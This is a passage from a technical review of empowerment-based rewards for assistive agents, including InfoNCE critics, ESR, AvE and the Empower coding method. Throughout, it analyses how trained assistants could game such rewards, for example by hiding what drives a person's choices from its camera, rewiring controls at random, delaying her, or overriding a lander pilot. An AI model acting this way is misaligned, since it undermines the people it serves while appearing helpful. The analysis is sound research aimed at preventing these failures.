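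The fixed ν sets the scale of the scores. Suppose there are eight candidate lamps, ν is 1, and one of the lamps matches the button. In one out of nine such batches, the match is a coincidence and there is no true partner. A critic that scores the match 8 assigns "none" the probability 1 ÷ (1 + 8), which is correct. A score of 80 would make that probability 1/81 and a score of 1 would make it 1/2, and training penalises both. Ryu and colleagues prove that the best critic for this task is the density ratio, with no free constant, provided the network can represent it and the data are unlimited.

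The estimators were compared on Gaussian data, images of handwritten digits and numerical representations of film reviews, with true information from 2 to 10 bits and 20 runs each. The anchored version followed the true value most closely in all three. The batch size for the images and reviews was 64, so ordinary InfoNCE estimates could not exceed 6 bits there.

A second test used the ratio for individual pairs, which is closer to what a per-step reward requires. The task was to predict which proteins interact, scored by the probability that a true pair ranks above a false one. The anchored critic scored 0.80 for one class of proteins and 0.97 for another, compared with 0.77 and 0.95 for the next-best method. These differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so the ranking is tentative. Ryu and colleagues left out ordinary InfoNCE because its arbitrary constants make scores for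 different proteins incomparable.

The anchor made little difference to learning image representations. A simple classifier on top of the learned features was right 65.98% of the time with InfoNCE and 65.74% with the anchor. Most people who use InfoNCE use it for this purpose, where the constant seems not to matter, and that may be why reading its critic as a density ratio has done little visible harm. The misreading matters more when the critic is used as a reward.

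The anchored estimate can still exceed the true value. Benchmarks measure its average accuracy on data like the training data, but a policy may favor states where the learned ratio is too high.

### Which estimates can exceed the truth

The same problem affects estimates that subtract one learned quantity from another, such as the difference of entropies that McAllester and Stratos proposed. In tests by Reinhardt and colleagues, this method gave estimates that were too high when the system was strongly nonlinear. One network predicted the response given the signal, which was easy because that distribution was Gaussian at each step. The other predicted the response without the signal, which was harder, so it overestimated the entropy and made the difference too high.

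The table gives the position of each estimate relative to the true mutual information under the person's current behaviour.

| Estimate | Average over many fresh batches | One batch |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bound, entropy of actions known | at or below the truth | can be above |
| InfoNCE | at or below | can be above, but never over log N |
| Mixture of InfoNCE and NWJ | at or below | can be above |
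| NWJ | at or below | often above |
| MINE | can be above | can be above |
| SMILE | can be above, even with unlimited data | can be above |
| Difference of entropies | can be above | can be above |
| InfoNCE critic's score alone | anywhere | anywhere |
| Anchored critic's score alone | either side, exact for an ideal critic | either side |

An estimate is guaranteed to be at or below the true value on average only if the pairs come from the person's current behaviour, as the decoder bound also requires, and the critic has not learned from the batch it scores. If the critic has learned from that batch, even NWJ can be too high on average. NWJ and MINE have no ceiling, so their errors can be much larger than InfoNCE's. With a batch of 256, a critic that has memorised the noise on a dead panel can raise the InfoNCE estimate to at most 5.5 nats. If the critic scores each memorised pair 50 and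 every other pair 0, the MINE estimate will be about 50 nats, because the shuffled pairs will almost never include a memorised one.

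## Rewards built from successor representations

InfoNCE does not fix the scale of its critic's scores, so a raw score is a poor estimate of information. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., NeurIPS 2024) presents Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), one of the main methods for training assistants on human empowerment. ESR still uses raw scores. Its reward is the difference between two of them, one from a network that takes the person's latest action as input and one from a network that does not. The subtraction removes part of the problem with raw scores.

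### Three networks and a subtraction

A successor representation summarises which states tend to follow a given state and action. ESR samples a future state, s+, by moving forward from the current state s and stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, s+ is about ten steps ahead on average. ESR's objective is the information that the person's action carries about s+, given s, summed over the episode with later steps discounted by the same γ. Because the objective includes later steps, an assistant can accept a low value now to bring the person to a state where they have more influence.

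ESR trains three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, 100 in the standard setup:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) takes the state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) takes the state and the assistant's action only.
- ψ(s+) takes the later state.

The score of a situation and a later state is the dot product of their two lists. Myers and colleagues train the networks with two contrastive losses, one that matches φ to ψ and one that matches φ′ to ψ. Each loss runs InfoNCE in both directions, which is what "symmetrised" means here. One direction is the usual one, from a situation to its later state. In the other, the classifier gets a later state and must find the situation that led to it. At the best possible fit, the scores are

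φ·ψ = log [p(s+ | s, a_R, a_H) ÷ p(s+)] − log C1

φ′·ψ = log [p(s+ | s, a_R) ÷ p(s+)] − log C2

where C1 and C2 are unknown constants. Subtracting cancels p(s+), the overall frequency of the later state:

(φ − φ′)·ψ = log [p(s+ | s, a_R, a_H) ÷ p(s+ | s, a_R)] + log (C2 ÷ C1)

The left-hand side is the assistant's reward. The logarithm on the right measures how much more likely the person's action made the state that followed, and its average is a mutual information.

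The subtraction helps with the 1,024 rooms that each have their own eight-button panel. The room and button together make the lamp that lights 8,192 times more likely than it is in general, so the ideal φ score is 13 bits. The room alone makes it 1,024 times more likely, so the ideal φ′ score is 10 bits, and the reward is the correct 3 bits. A batch of 256 doesn't rule out these scores, because the log N ceiling limits only the InfoNCE loss. It does make the correct reward harder to learn, because a sample shares its room with another sample in the batch only about 22% of the time. Otherwise, the network can find the right lamp from the room alone.

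The training loop starts by letting the person and the current assistant act together, and it stores their episodes in a replay buffer, a collection of past experience. It then updates the three networks on samples from the buffer and updates the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning on the new reward, and it repeats this until training converges. Myers and colleagues name the learner as soft actor-critic in the main text and as soft Q-learning in an appendix. Both methods add a bonus for varied actions to the reward. (The "critic" in soft actor-critic predicts future reward and has nothing to do with the contrastive kind.)

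### What imperfect networks do to the reward

Unlike an InfoNCE reading, the ESR reward has no ceiling, and its average can exceed the true information. To see by how much, suppose that the scores of φ and φ′ correspond to proper probabilities q1(s+ | s, a_H) and q0(s+ | s), leaving the assistant's action out of the notation. Then

average reward = I(A_H; S+ | s) + E[KL(p(s+ | s) ‖ q0)] − E[KL(p(s+ | s, a_H) ‖ q1)]

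This equals the true information, plus the error of the network that is not given the person's action, minus the error of the network that is. The decoder reward with a model of the person has the same form, with the human model in the role of φ′. A situation therefore looks empowering if φ′ fits it badly and φ fits it well.

That could easily happen, because the person's action can reveal something about the state that the networks have not learned to represent. Suppose all eight buttons in a room are dead. A sign shows a number from 1 to 8, which changes from visit to visit, and the lamp with that number lights whatever she does. Out of habit, she presses the button with the same number. The state already determines the lamp, so the true information is zero. If neither network has learned to use the sign, φ′ gives each lamp a probability of 1/8, which is an error of 3 bits. φ also receives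 her press, which matches the sign, so it predicts the lamp perfectly. The reward is therefore 3 bits, the same as on a working panel.

| Situation | True information (bits) | Error of φ′ | Error of φ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working panel, both networks fitted | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Working panel, φ has not learned to use her press | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Four dead buttons, both networks fitted | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
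| Dead panel with a sign, both networks unable to read it | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An assistant that takes her from the half-dead panel to the room with the sign raises its reward by 1 bit while her true information falls from 2 bits to none. Myers and colleagues give the networks each action as a separate channel in the simplest possible form, whereas a sign would be a pattern somewhere in an image. At least early in training, the press would therefore be much easier to use than the sign. More training on such rooms would reduce the error of φ′ and remove the excess.

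### Offsets that are constant only at the optimum

The formula assumes that each network's scores correspond to probabilities that sum to 1, but raw scores need not. Let Z be the sum of e^score × p(s+) over all later states s+. If Z is not 1, the raw score contains an extra log Z, and the average reward contains the average log Z of φ minus that of φ′. Myers and colleagues treat these terms as the constants C1 and C2 and argue that a constant does not affect which policy is best.

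The loss determines whether the offsets are constant. With one-directional InfoNCE, the offset can vary with the state and the action. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the highest-scoring action may then not be the one most likely to lead to the desired state. In ESR, a one-directional loss would let the offset vary with the assistant's action. If φ added 3 bits whenever the assistant had unplugged the panel, and φ′ added nothing, unplugging it would raise the reward by 3 bits.

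The reverse direction of the symmetrised loss penalises this. When the classifier is given a later state and must identify the situation it came from, the extra 3 bits make it favour the unplugged situations by a factor of eight. Training lowers their scores until the classifier's predictions match the true frequencies. At the joint optimum of both directions, only a single constant per network remains, as Myers and colleagues claim.

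The argument has a gap where situations never lead to the same later states. Suppose that unplugging is permanent, and that the panel is always dark afterward and never dark otherwise. No later state is compatible with both a plugged and an unplugged panel, so the classifier never has to compare the two. It can raise all the scores between unplugged situations and dark panels by 3 bits without increasing its loss in either direction. φ and φ′ can each acquire such an offset, and the two offsets can differ. The offset is therefore best determined among situations that a person can move between, and worst determined for irreversible changes, where a mistake would matter most. How large these offsets become in practice is unknown.

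The networks may also be unable to reach the optimum. With 100 numbers per list, the table of scores has a rank of at most 100, and the optimal table for an environment with thousands of states may have a higher rank.

Even a true constant is harmless only if the assistant's policy doesn't affect how long an episode lasts. If the episode ends when the person finishes her task and the constant is 0.5 bits per step, the assistant gets an extra 0.5 bits of reward for each step it delays her.

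*Arrive and Survive* (2026), which trains agents to reach goals safely, removes the offset directly. It takes each score and subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^score over randomly drawn later states. In theory, this fixes the scale separately for each situation. But an ESR designer using this method would have to estimate the average from samples, and a few rare matches can dominate the estimate, as they do in MINE.

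Myers and colleagues also tried to remove a different nuisance, which is that the reward depends on the particular later state drawn. If the outputs of ψ follow a standard Gaussian distribution, one can average over them exactly, and the reward becomes

C1 · e^(‖φ‖²/2) · (φ − φ′)·φ

where ‖φ‖ is the length of the list φ. The exponential factor is the same everywhere only if φ has the same length in every situation. Otherwise, raising ‖φ‖² from 4 to 6 multiplies the reward by 2.7, whether or not the person has more influence. This version did less well in their experiments, which they attribute to the additional structure that the Gaussian assumption demands of the representations.

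### The assistant's own action as an input

The objective that Myers and colleagues define is not conditioned on the assistant's action, but both φ and φ′ take that action as input. Their derivation drops the action from one line to the next. The networks therefore measure the influence of the person's action given the assistant's action.

On the panel, ESR's reward can differ completely from her true information. Suppose that at the moment she presses a button, the assistant chooses one of eight wirings, each of which shifts the lamps by a different number of places, and that the state records only the lamps. If the assistant chooses at random, the lamp that lights is random from her point of view, and her true information is zero. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out from the lamp which button she pressed, so ESR gives a reward of 3 bits. It gives the same reward for leaving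 the wiring alone, so soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions would then favour random rewiring.

Random rewiring can raise the reward even without the bonus. If the ordinary wiring misfires one time in ten and the random wirings never do, rewiring at random raises the reward from 2.25 bits to 3 bits, while the true information falls from 2.25 bits to zero.

Myers and colleagues tested a version without the assistant's action in the gridworld described below, and it learned noticeably worse, especially with many obstacles. They suggest that knowing the assistant's action makes the estimate less noisy and the true later state easier to pick out. That is plausible, but the version that performed better is the one that departs from the stated objective. A designer could keep the action as an input and penalise the assistant for unpredictable behaviour, though none of their experiments did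 so.

### A theorem about the person's reward

The case for effective empowerment as an objective rests partly on a theorem. Suppose the person has a reward function, meaning a number for how much she values each state, and that she is "Boltzmann-rational": she chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where value is the discounted reward she can expect after it. A large β means that she nearly always picks the best action, and β = 0 means that she picks at random. Myers and colleagues prove that, for γ close enough to 1,

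√E ≤ (β ÷ e) · J

where E is the true effective empowerment in nats, J is her average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is 2.718. Rearranged, the inequality gives a floor for her reward, J ≥ e√E ÷ β. It depends on two further assumptions. Her reward function comes from a uniform distribution, so that no state is more likely than any other to be one she values. And every state is reachable.

The proof first lets γ approach 1, which puts s+ so far in the future that a single action no longer affects it directly. Her action can then carry information about s+ only because both depend on what she wants, so it carries no more information about s+ than about her reward function. The second step bounds this information. When she chooses among k options with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of her action is at least log k − (β/e)², so her choices can reveal at most (β/e)² nats about her reward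 function. The final step brings in the reward she obtains.

The information in the proof is thus mostly what her action reveals about her goal, whereas an empowerment reward is supposed to measure what her action changes. The proof also requires the distant future to be independent of what she did at the start, which is a stronger condition than reachability. Without it, the inequality can fail. Suppose her first press permanently lights one of two lamps, with β = 1. Each lamp is equally likely across all the goals she might have, so her empowerment is close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and its square root is 0.83. The right-hand side can be at most 1/e, or 0.37. She can reach either lamp, but she can't undo her press. The theorem therefore seems to apply only where nothing she does is permanent.

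*The Geometry of Empowerment*, a later paper by Ji and three of the same researchers, narrows the link further. It proves that potential empowerment is a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to an unknown task, provided the number of states is finite and the tasks favour no states in particular. It also shows that in continuous environments, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment while offering arbitrarily little ability to adapt. If some tasks are much more likely than others, an empowered state can offer no ability to adapt.

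More importantly for an assistant, E in the theorem is true empowerment, while the assistant maximises a learned estimate of it. Suppose β = 10 and true empowerment is 0.5 nats, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.19. If the learned estimate is 2 nats, a designer who puts that number into the theorem will get a bound of 0.38, which the theorem does not support. A policy that raised the estimate from 0.5 to 2 by inflation would leave the true bound unchanged or lower it.

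In a geometric remark, the paper equates the mutual information with the distance between the average distribution of later states and the furthest one the person can bring about. This is true only when her behaviour achieves capacity. Under any other behaviour, the information is the average distance, as in Ji and colleagues' definition. For the woman who always presses button 3, the furthest distribution is infinitely far away, because the other lamps never light, yet her effective empowerment is zero. An assistant with the ESR reward has no incentive to keep the unused buttons working.

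### What the experiments measured

Myers and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, both with simulated people. The first used an obstacle gridworld from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), in which the person tries to reach a goal square and the assistant can move blocks one step at a time in any direction. The original had two blocks, and Myers and colleagues added versions with 5, 7 and 10. They compared ESR with three alternatives: the earlier method, which scores empowerment by how widely the person's final states vary; methods that infer the person's goal or reward; and an assistant that acts at random.

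With two blocks, ESR and the variance method reached about the same final reward, but ESR took longer. With more blocks, ESR did much better, and the variance method did worse than acting at random. These results are averages over 20 training runs. In a further test, an assistant that maximised only the immediate ESR reward did far worse than one that planned ahead with γ = 0.9.

The second set used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the assistant sees the kitchen as an image-like grid. The simulated person had learned to play by imitating recorded behaviour. The table gives the game score for three kitchen layouts.

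| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Variance of final states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in every layout, beating the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32%. Comparing it with the other trained methods makes its advantage look larger, because none of them clearly beat the random assistant in any layout. The Coordination Ring figures come from only five training runs.

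These scores are evidence that the reward leads to helpful behaviour. The assistant never received the game score as a reward, whereas the social navigation robot's reward also penalised collisions. If the assistant had severely inflated its estimate, for example by immobilising the person in a place the networks misjudged, the scores would almost certainly have fallen below those of a random assistant.

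One example from Coordination Ring also fits the theory. The assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Following her choice of pot makes that choice easier to infer from later states, which is what we would expect if true information increased.

The scores provide much less evidence about the accuracy of the estimate. The paper uses task reward to test whether the representations "effectively estimate empowerment". But an estimate that was wrong by a factor of three everywhere would produce the same policy as an accurate one, and so would an estimate that was very wrong only about situations the assistant never reached. A disappointing score such as 8.4 could result from a poor estimate, an objective that doesn't match the game, or insufficient training. Distinguishing these causes requires knowing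 the true mutual information.

Myers and colleagues don't compare the estimate with an exact value in the main text or the appendices. The closest they come is a plot of the learned estimate during one gridworld run. The estimate becomes positive early and stays positive, which they take to mean that the assistant gets a reward for empowering actions. However, because of the unknown constant log (C2 ÷ C1), the estimate can be positive when the true information is zero. They could have made an exact comparison in the smallest case, because there are only 6,900 ways to place a person and two blocks on a 25-square grid like the one they illustrate, compared with about 49 million for a person and ten blocks.

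Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) made such a comparison in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, for an estimator modelled on ESR. Their method, EELMA, subtracts the same kind of scores but measures how much influence a language model agent has over its own text-based environment. They tested it on 5 × 5 gridworlds and on the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 81 configurations, and computed the true values by counting transitions. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values across states was between 0.80 and 0.94.

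This is encouraging for ESR, since a reward mainly needs to rank states correctly. But the agents in these tests were pursuing ordinary goals, and nobody trained them to raise the estimate. With a correlation of 0.80, the estimate could still overrate some states, and training an agent on it would reward the agent for finding them. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that leftover offsets can bias the estimate, though they expect the offsets to vanish as the number of candidates in the batch grows. But the loss they print runs only from a situation to its later state, so it would not constrain the offsets at any batch size.

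### An assistant that can look away

Myers and colleagues list several limitations. The assistant must observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people, whereas Du and colleagues had run a user study of their variance method. Empowerment may also conflict with what someone wants. In the example Myers and colleagues give, having a child leaves a couple with fewer options for holidays, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having one. The method assumes there is only one person to empower. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) later found in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that empowering one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27–96% of randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

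The limitation most relevant to inflation is ESR's assumption that the assistant and the person share the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that reward hacking could result if an assistant can restrict the information in its own observations. They give no example, but there is one in the panel.

Suppose all eight buttons work. Left to herself, the person presses button 3 half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest, which gives her 2.40 bits of effective empowerment. The assistant can switch on a screen that highlights a random button before each press, and she habitually presses the highlighted button. When the assistant's camera can see the screen, φ′ can predict which button she will press and therefore which lamp will light. φ cannot predict the lamp any better, so the reward is zero and the assistant has no reason to use the screen.

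Now the assistant turns its camera so that it sees the lamps but not the screen, and her presses look random to it. φ′ gives each lamp a probability of 1/8, while φ, which receives her press, predicts the lamp with certainty. The reward is 3 bits, 0.6 bits more than when she made her own choices. Given the full state, including the screen, her true information has fallen from 2.40 bits to zero.

Both networks are exactly right about what the camera shows, so more training, a larger batch or a calibrated score would not help. The sign in the dead room produced the same kind of error, but more data fixed it because the networks had not yet learned to read the sign.

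The assistant can raise its reward by hiding whatever drives the person's choices, because this makes her look less predictable beforehand. Hiding part of the outcome lowers the reward, because an observer who sees less of the outcome can recover less about the press. If the camera could see only which half of the lamps had lit, for example, the reward would drop to 1 bit. A designer could prevent the assistant from raising its reward this way by training φ and φ′ on a record of the environment that the assistant's actions cannot alter, and using the assistant's own observations only as input to its policy.

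## Substitutes for the estimate: spread of outcomes and language-model likelihood

Mutual information is H(S′) − H(S′ | A), and ESR trains a network for each term. Some methods for training assistants keep only H(S′), the variety of outcomes, on the reasoning that a person with many possible futures probably has many options. A more recent method for coding assistants instead uses how well a language model can predict what the person types.

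### Spread of final states

ESR beat AvE (Assistance via Empowerment) in the crowded gridworlds. AvE simulates random action sequences from the current state and uses the variance of their end states as a score. The assistant's reward is an ordinary task reward plus this score times a weight. Du and colleagues call the score a proxy, and chose it because their assistant had to learn while a person was using it, which left no time for a proper estimate.

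Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the "choice" of another agent, the leader. They measure choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state n steps ahead, under the leader's own policy. It is never more than the logarithm of discrete choice.
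- Immediate choice looks one step ahead and assumes that every action leads to a different state, so it equals the entropy of the leader's next action.

None of these scores contains H(S′ | A). Suppose the eight lamps on the panel are in a row, numbered 1 to 8, and the person presses buttons at random. The table compares the information her presses carry with three measures of spread.

| Panel | Information (bits) | Entropy of outcomes (bits) | log2 of the number of outcomes | Variance of lamp number |
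|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each button lights its own lamp | 3.00 | 3 | 3 | 5.25 |
| One press in ten misfires | 2.25 | 3 | 3 | 5.25 |
| A random generator picks the lamp, whatever she presses | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Four buttons light lamp 1, four light lamp 8 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 12.25 |

The spread measures give the random panel the same score as the perfect one. An assistant that connects the generator to the half-dead panel raises the entropy from 2 bits to 3, while the person's information falls from 2 bits to zero. Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are, so it rates two distant lamps above eight lamps in a row, as the last row of the table shows. Immediate choice ignores the lamps, so it is 3 bits even on a panel with eight dead buttons, as long as the person presses at random.

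### What the methods assume about chance

Franzmeyer and colleagues show that empowerment, calculated for the leader's own policy, equals entropic choice minus H(S′ | A), so empowerment and entropic choice are equal if the environment is deterministic. Immediate choice needs the stronger assumption that no two actions lead to the same state.

AvE needs a weaker condition, which Du and colleagues describe as homogeneous noise and a high signal-to-noise ratio. To see why this could be enough, suppose a drone's final position is the sum of the pilot's push and a gust of wind, both Gaussian. The information is ½ log2 (total variance ÷ wind variance). If the wind is equally strong everywhere, a larger total variance always means more information, so AvE ranks places correctly. But suppose the pilot's pushes contribute a variance of 15 and the wind 1 in a sheltered yard, while the pushes contribute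 1 and the wind 24 on an exposed roof. The total variance is 16 in the yard and 25 on the roof, so AvE ranks the roof higher, even though the information is 2 bits in the yard and 0.03 bits on the roof.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their score can be misleading when noise varies between states, and an assistant trained on the score has an incentive to seek out places like the roof.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compute entropic choice given the assistant's own actions over the same steps, so the assistant gains nothing by moving about at random. This correction does not cover randomness that the assistant merely switches on. If the assistant connects the generator, the lamps still vary given that action, and the score stays at 3 bits.

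Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational leader, which chooses almost at random both when it has several good options and when nothing it does makes any difference. An assistant could therefore drive immediate choice to its maximum by putting every goal out of the leader's reach. This is an inference from the definition, and the experiments did not show it.

### How the spread measures performed

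Du and colleagues tested AvE in the block-moving gridworld that Myers and colleagues later extended. The world was small enough that they could also use a more direct measure, the logarithm of the number of distinct final states in 1,000 random trajectories. With the person boxed in at the centre by four blocks, assistants using either the count or the variance score succeeded in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also always succeeded, and it took 2.57 steps, against 4.8 for the count and 6.71 for the variance score. When it had to consider every square as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the true goal and she then had no way to show that it was wrong.

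With the person in a corner, the variance score failed in one trial out of 100, also by blocking the goal. These are good results for such a crude score, but blocks in the gridworld do not move by themselves, so the trials could not test what happens when outcomes vary by chance.

The second test was *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot network sees the craft and the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags, and it can replace the player's input with its own. The copilot's reward combined the game's reward for landing with a small bonus, the variance of the craft's final position over ten random rollouts. Twenty people each played 50 episodes with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a highly significant difference.

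It is less clear that the bonus measured the players' control. It depends on what the craft could do from its current position under random controls, not on whether the player's inputs get through. A copilot that ignored the player but kept the craft manoeuvrable would still earn the full bonus. Du and colleagues report that when the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. They conclude that optimising mainly for empowerment can produce an assistant that prevents landing altogether. Even at the weight they chose, players' comments suggested that the craft was more stable but that players had lost some control of the left and right thrusters. In simulations, the bonus raised the success rate of a "pilot" that never touched the controls from 5.9% to 9.7%. That pilot has no effective empowerment to increase, so the bonus must have helped in some other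 way, presumably by steadying the craft.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested AvE and their own measures on two small grids. In one, the assistant has to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader. Their assistant learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead, while the AvE assistant did it with a horizon of 3 steps but not with 1 or 12. In the other grid, the leader's target is at the end of a dead-end hallway. With a short horizon, their assistant stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. The AvE assistant did the same with horizons of 3 and 12 steps. Their own method led to blocking even though it measured correctly, since a leader in a dead end does have fewer moves available. For AvE, they suspect that the score also includes the assistant's own options.

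For larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice alone. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader reached 55% of its maximum immediate choice and 94% of its maximum reward, compared with 19% and 4% with a random partner. An assistant trained to raise immediate choice helped the leader about as much as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, assistants trained to raise immediate choice protected the leader better than those trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to immediate choice giving feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed only when an adversary caught it. In these games, the leader's uncertainty about its next action was a good sign that it was doing well. However, the assistant's reward was computed directly from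 the leader's policy network, which would not be available if the leader were a person.

### Assuming that the person acts at random

Another simplification, used by Yang and colleagues, keeps both parts of the mutual information but simulates the user as if she chose her actions uniformly at random, so the assistant does not need a model of her habits. They compute the information between the simulated action sequences and the states they lead to. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*, they describe the result as a lower bound on her effective empowerment.

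This is not true in general. If each action always produces its own distinct outcome, the information equals the entropy of her actions, which is largest when she chooses uniformly. The estimate is then the capacity, which is an upper bound on her effective empowerment. On the perfect panel the estimate is 3 bits, but the person who always presses button 3 has no effective empowerment.

The estimate can also be too low. If seven buttons light lamp 1 and the eighth lights lamp 2, random pressing gives 0.54 bits, but a person who chooses each lamp half the time gets 1 bit. Longer sequences in a gridworld are similar, because many random walks end on the same few squares and a person who chooses where to go can do better. The estimate cannot exceed the capacity, so it is a lower bound on potential empowerment.

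The estimate is probably too high for the simulated users in Yang and colleagues' own setup. The later version of the paper defines effective empowerment under the policies that people actually follow. The simulated users may follow a planner that heads for a goal, and the state includes that goal. If the planner is deterministic, an observer who knows the state also knows the users' next actions, so their effective empowerment is zero.

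Drawing the actions at random protects against the trick with the "recommended" label, which made a person predictable and raised the decoder's estimate. Her real presses no longer enter the calculation, so the assistant gains nothing by influencing them. But the estimate also no longer depends on which options she uses. Suppose she always presses button 3 on a panel where only buttons 1 to 4 work. If the assistant rewires it so that every button except button 3 works, she never sees her lamp again, yet the uniform estimate rises from 2 bits to 3 because darkness now identifies button 3. This is inflation relative to her effective empowerment, which was zero before and after, but a real gain in her potential empowerment, which rises from 2.32 bits to 3.

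Heitzig and Potham instead base their measure of power on an explicit model of the person, including her limited rationality and what she expects the assistant and other people to do. The difficulty then lies in getting that model right, as with the decoder bound. Changing how the user's options are measured also doesn't protect other people. In one of Yang and colleagues' environments, assistants trained only to empower the user learned to freeze a bystander in place.

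### Completing what a language model can predict

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants that suggest the next piece of a program. Its method, Empower, is based on the observation that a programmer writing boilerplate has little influence, because the next lines are easy to guess. The assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

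The method takes a program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how likely the actual continuation is, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). It keeps the longest continuation for which

−log2 (probability of the whole continuation) < η

where the designer chooses η. With η = 0.32, as in the simulated experiments, the probability must stay above 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the product after three is 0.92 and after four 0.55, so the method keeps three. The assistant then learns by ordinary supervised training to produce those three tokens and stop.

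Ellis and colleagues connect this to effective empowerment as follows. The information between the programmer's next token and the later text is at most the entropy of that token. They replace the unknown probabilities of the programmer with those of the language model, and the average with a single sample, which gives

effective empowerment ≲ −log (model's probability of the token she wrote)

The average surprise is still an upper bound on the entropy when a language model's probabilities replace the true ones, because using the wrong probabilities can only increase it. The surprise of a single sample can be lower than the entropy. If she writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the surprise of the common token is only 0.15 bits.

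An upper bound on empowerment is informative when it is low. Text that the model can easily predict cannot give the programmer much influence, so it is reasonable to let the assistant write it. A high bound does not guarantee that she has much influence. In the paper's formal setup the program only ever grows, so the later text always contains the token she wrote. The first inequality is therefore an equality, and the empowerment being bounded is how unpredictable her typing is.

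Training used 4,138 programming problems. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the text that stood in for the human's. It also played the programmer in the main simulation, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. A second set of experiments used Llama-3.3-70B for both roles. The table compares the share of 554 test problems that the simulated programmer solved with each assistant to the share it solved with the best alternative. The alternatives were untrained models and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

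| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, although its margin in the fifth is about the size of the standard error. The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but that figure matches only one pairing, in which the rate rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. The average gain over the same baseline (training on the next 20 tokens) across all six pairings is about 107%. The tables do not include results for the simulated programmer working alone, so they show which assistant is better but not how much any of them helps.

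In a double-blind study, 18 people then compared Empower with an untrained model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower, 9.6 per suggestion compared with 12.9. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. This is decent evidence that people like an assistant that stops early. The study did not measure whether anyone's influence over the program increased. It also used a much looser threshold, η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1/16.

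Empower gives the assistant almost no opportunity to inflate its score. It uses the score only once, to select training examples before training begins, and the model that computes the score stays fixed. The assistant then learns to imitate the selected text and gets no reward for raising the score of what the programmer types later.

Reinforcement learning on the same score would change this, though what follows is inference, since Ellis and colleagues trained no assistant that way. Suppose the reward were the negative log-probability the language model gives to whatever the programmer types after a suggestion. On average, this equals the true entropy of what she types plus the model's error, so the assistant could earn reward by steering the program towards code that the model predicts badly. If a programmer always calls her counter "idx" and the model gives that name a probability of 1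 in 1,000, each use scores about 10 bits, even though anyone who knows her habit could predict it. The assistant could also earn reward by stopping wherever the next token is arbitrary, such as in the middle of a random password, where the unpredictability is real but does not help her write the program. If the assistant were instead rewarded for long, likely suggestions, it could pad the program with comments and imports.

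### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

EELMA, the estimator modelled on ESR that Song and colleagues compared with exact values in small games, includes the term that the spread measures omit. A pretrained language encoder turns the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers, which the contrastive networks take as input. Two descriptions of the same position get similar lists. When Song and colleagues reworded the game descriptions at random, counting identical strings gave an average error of 0.30 bits in the gridworld, compared with 0.05 bits for EELMA.

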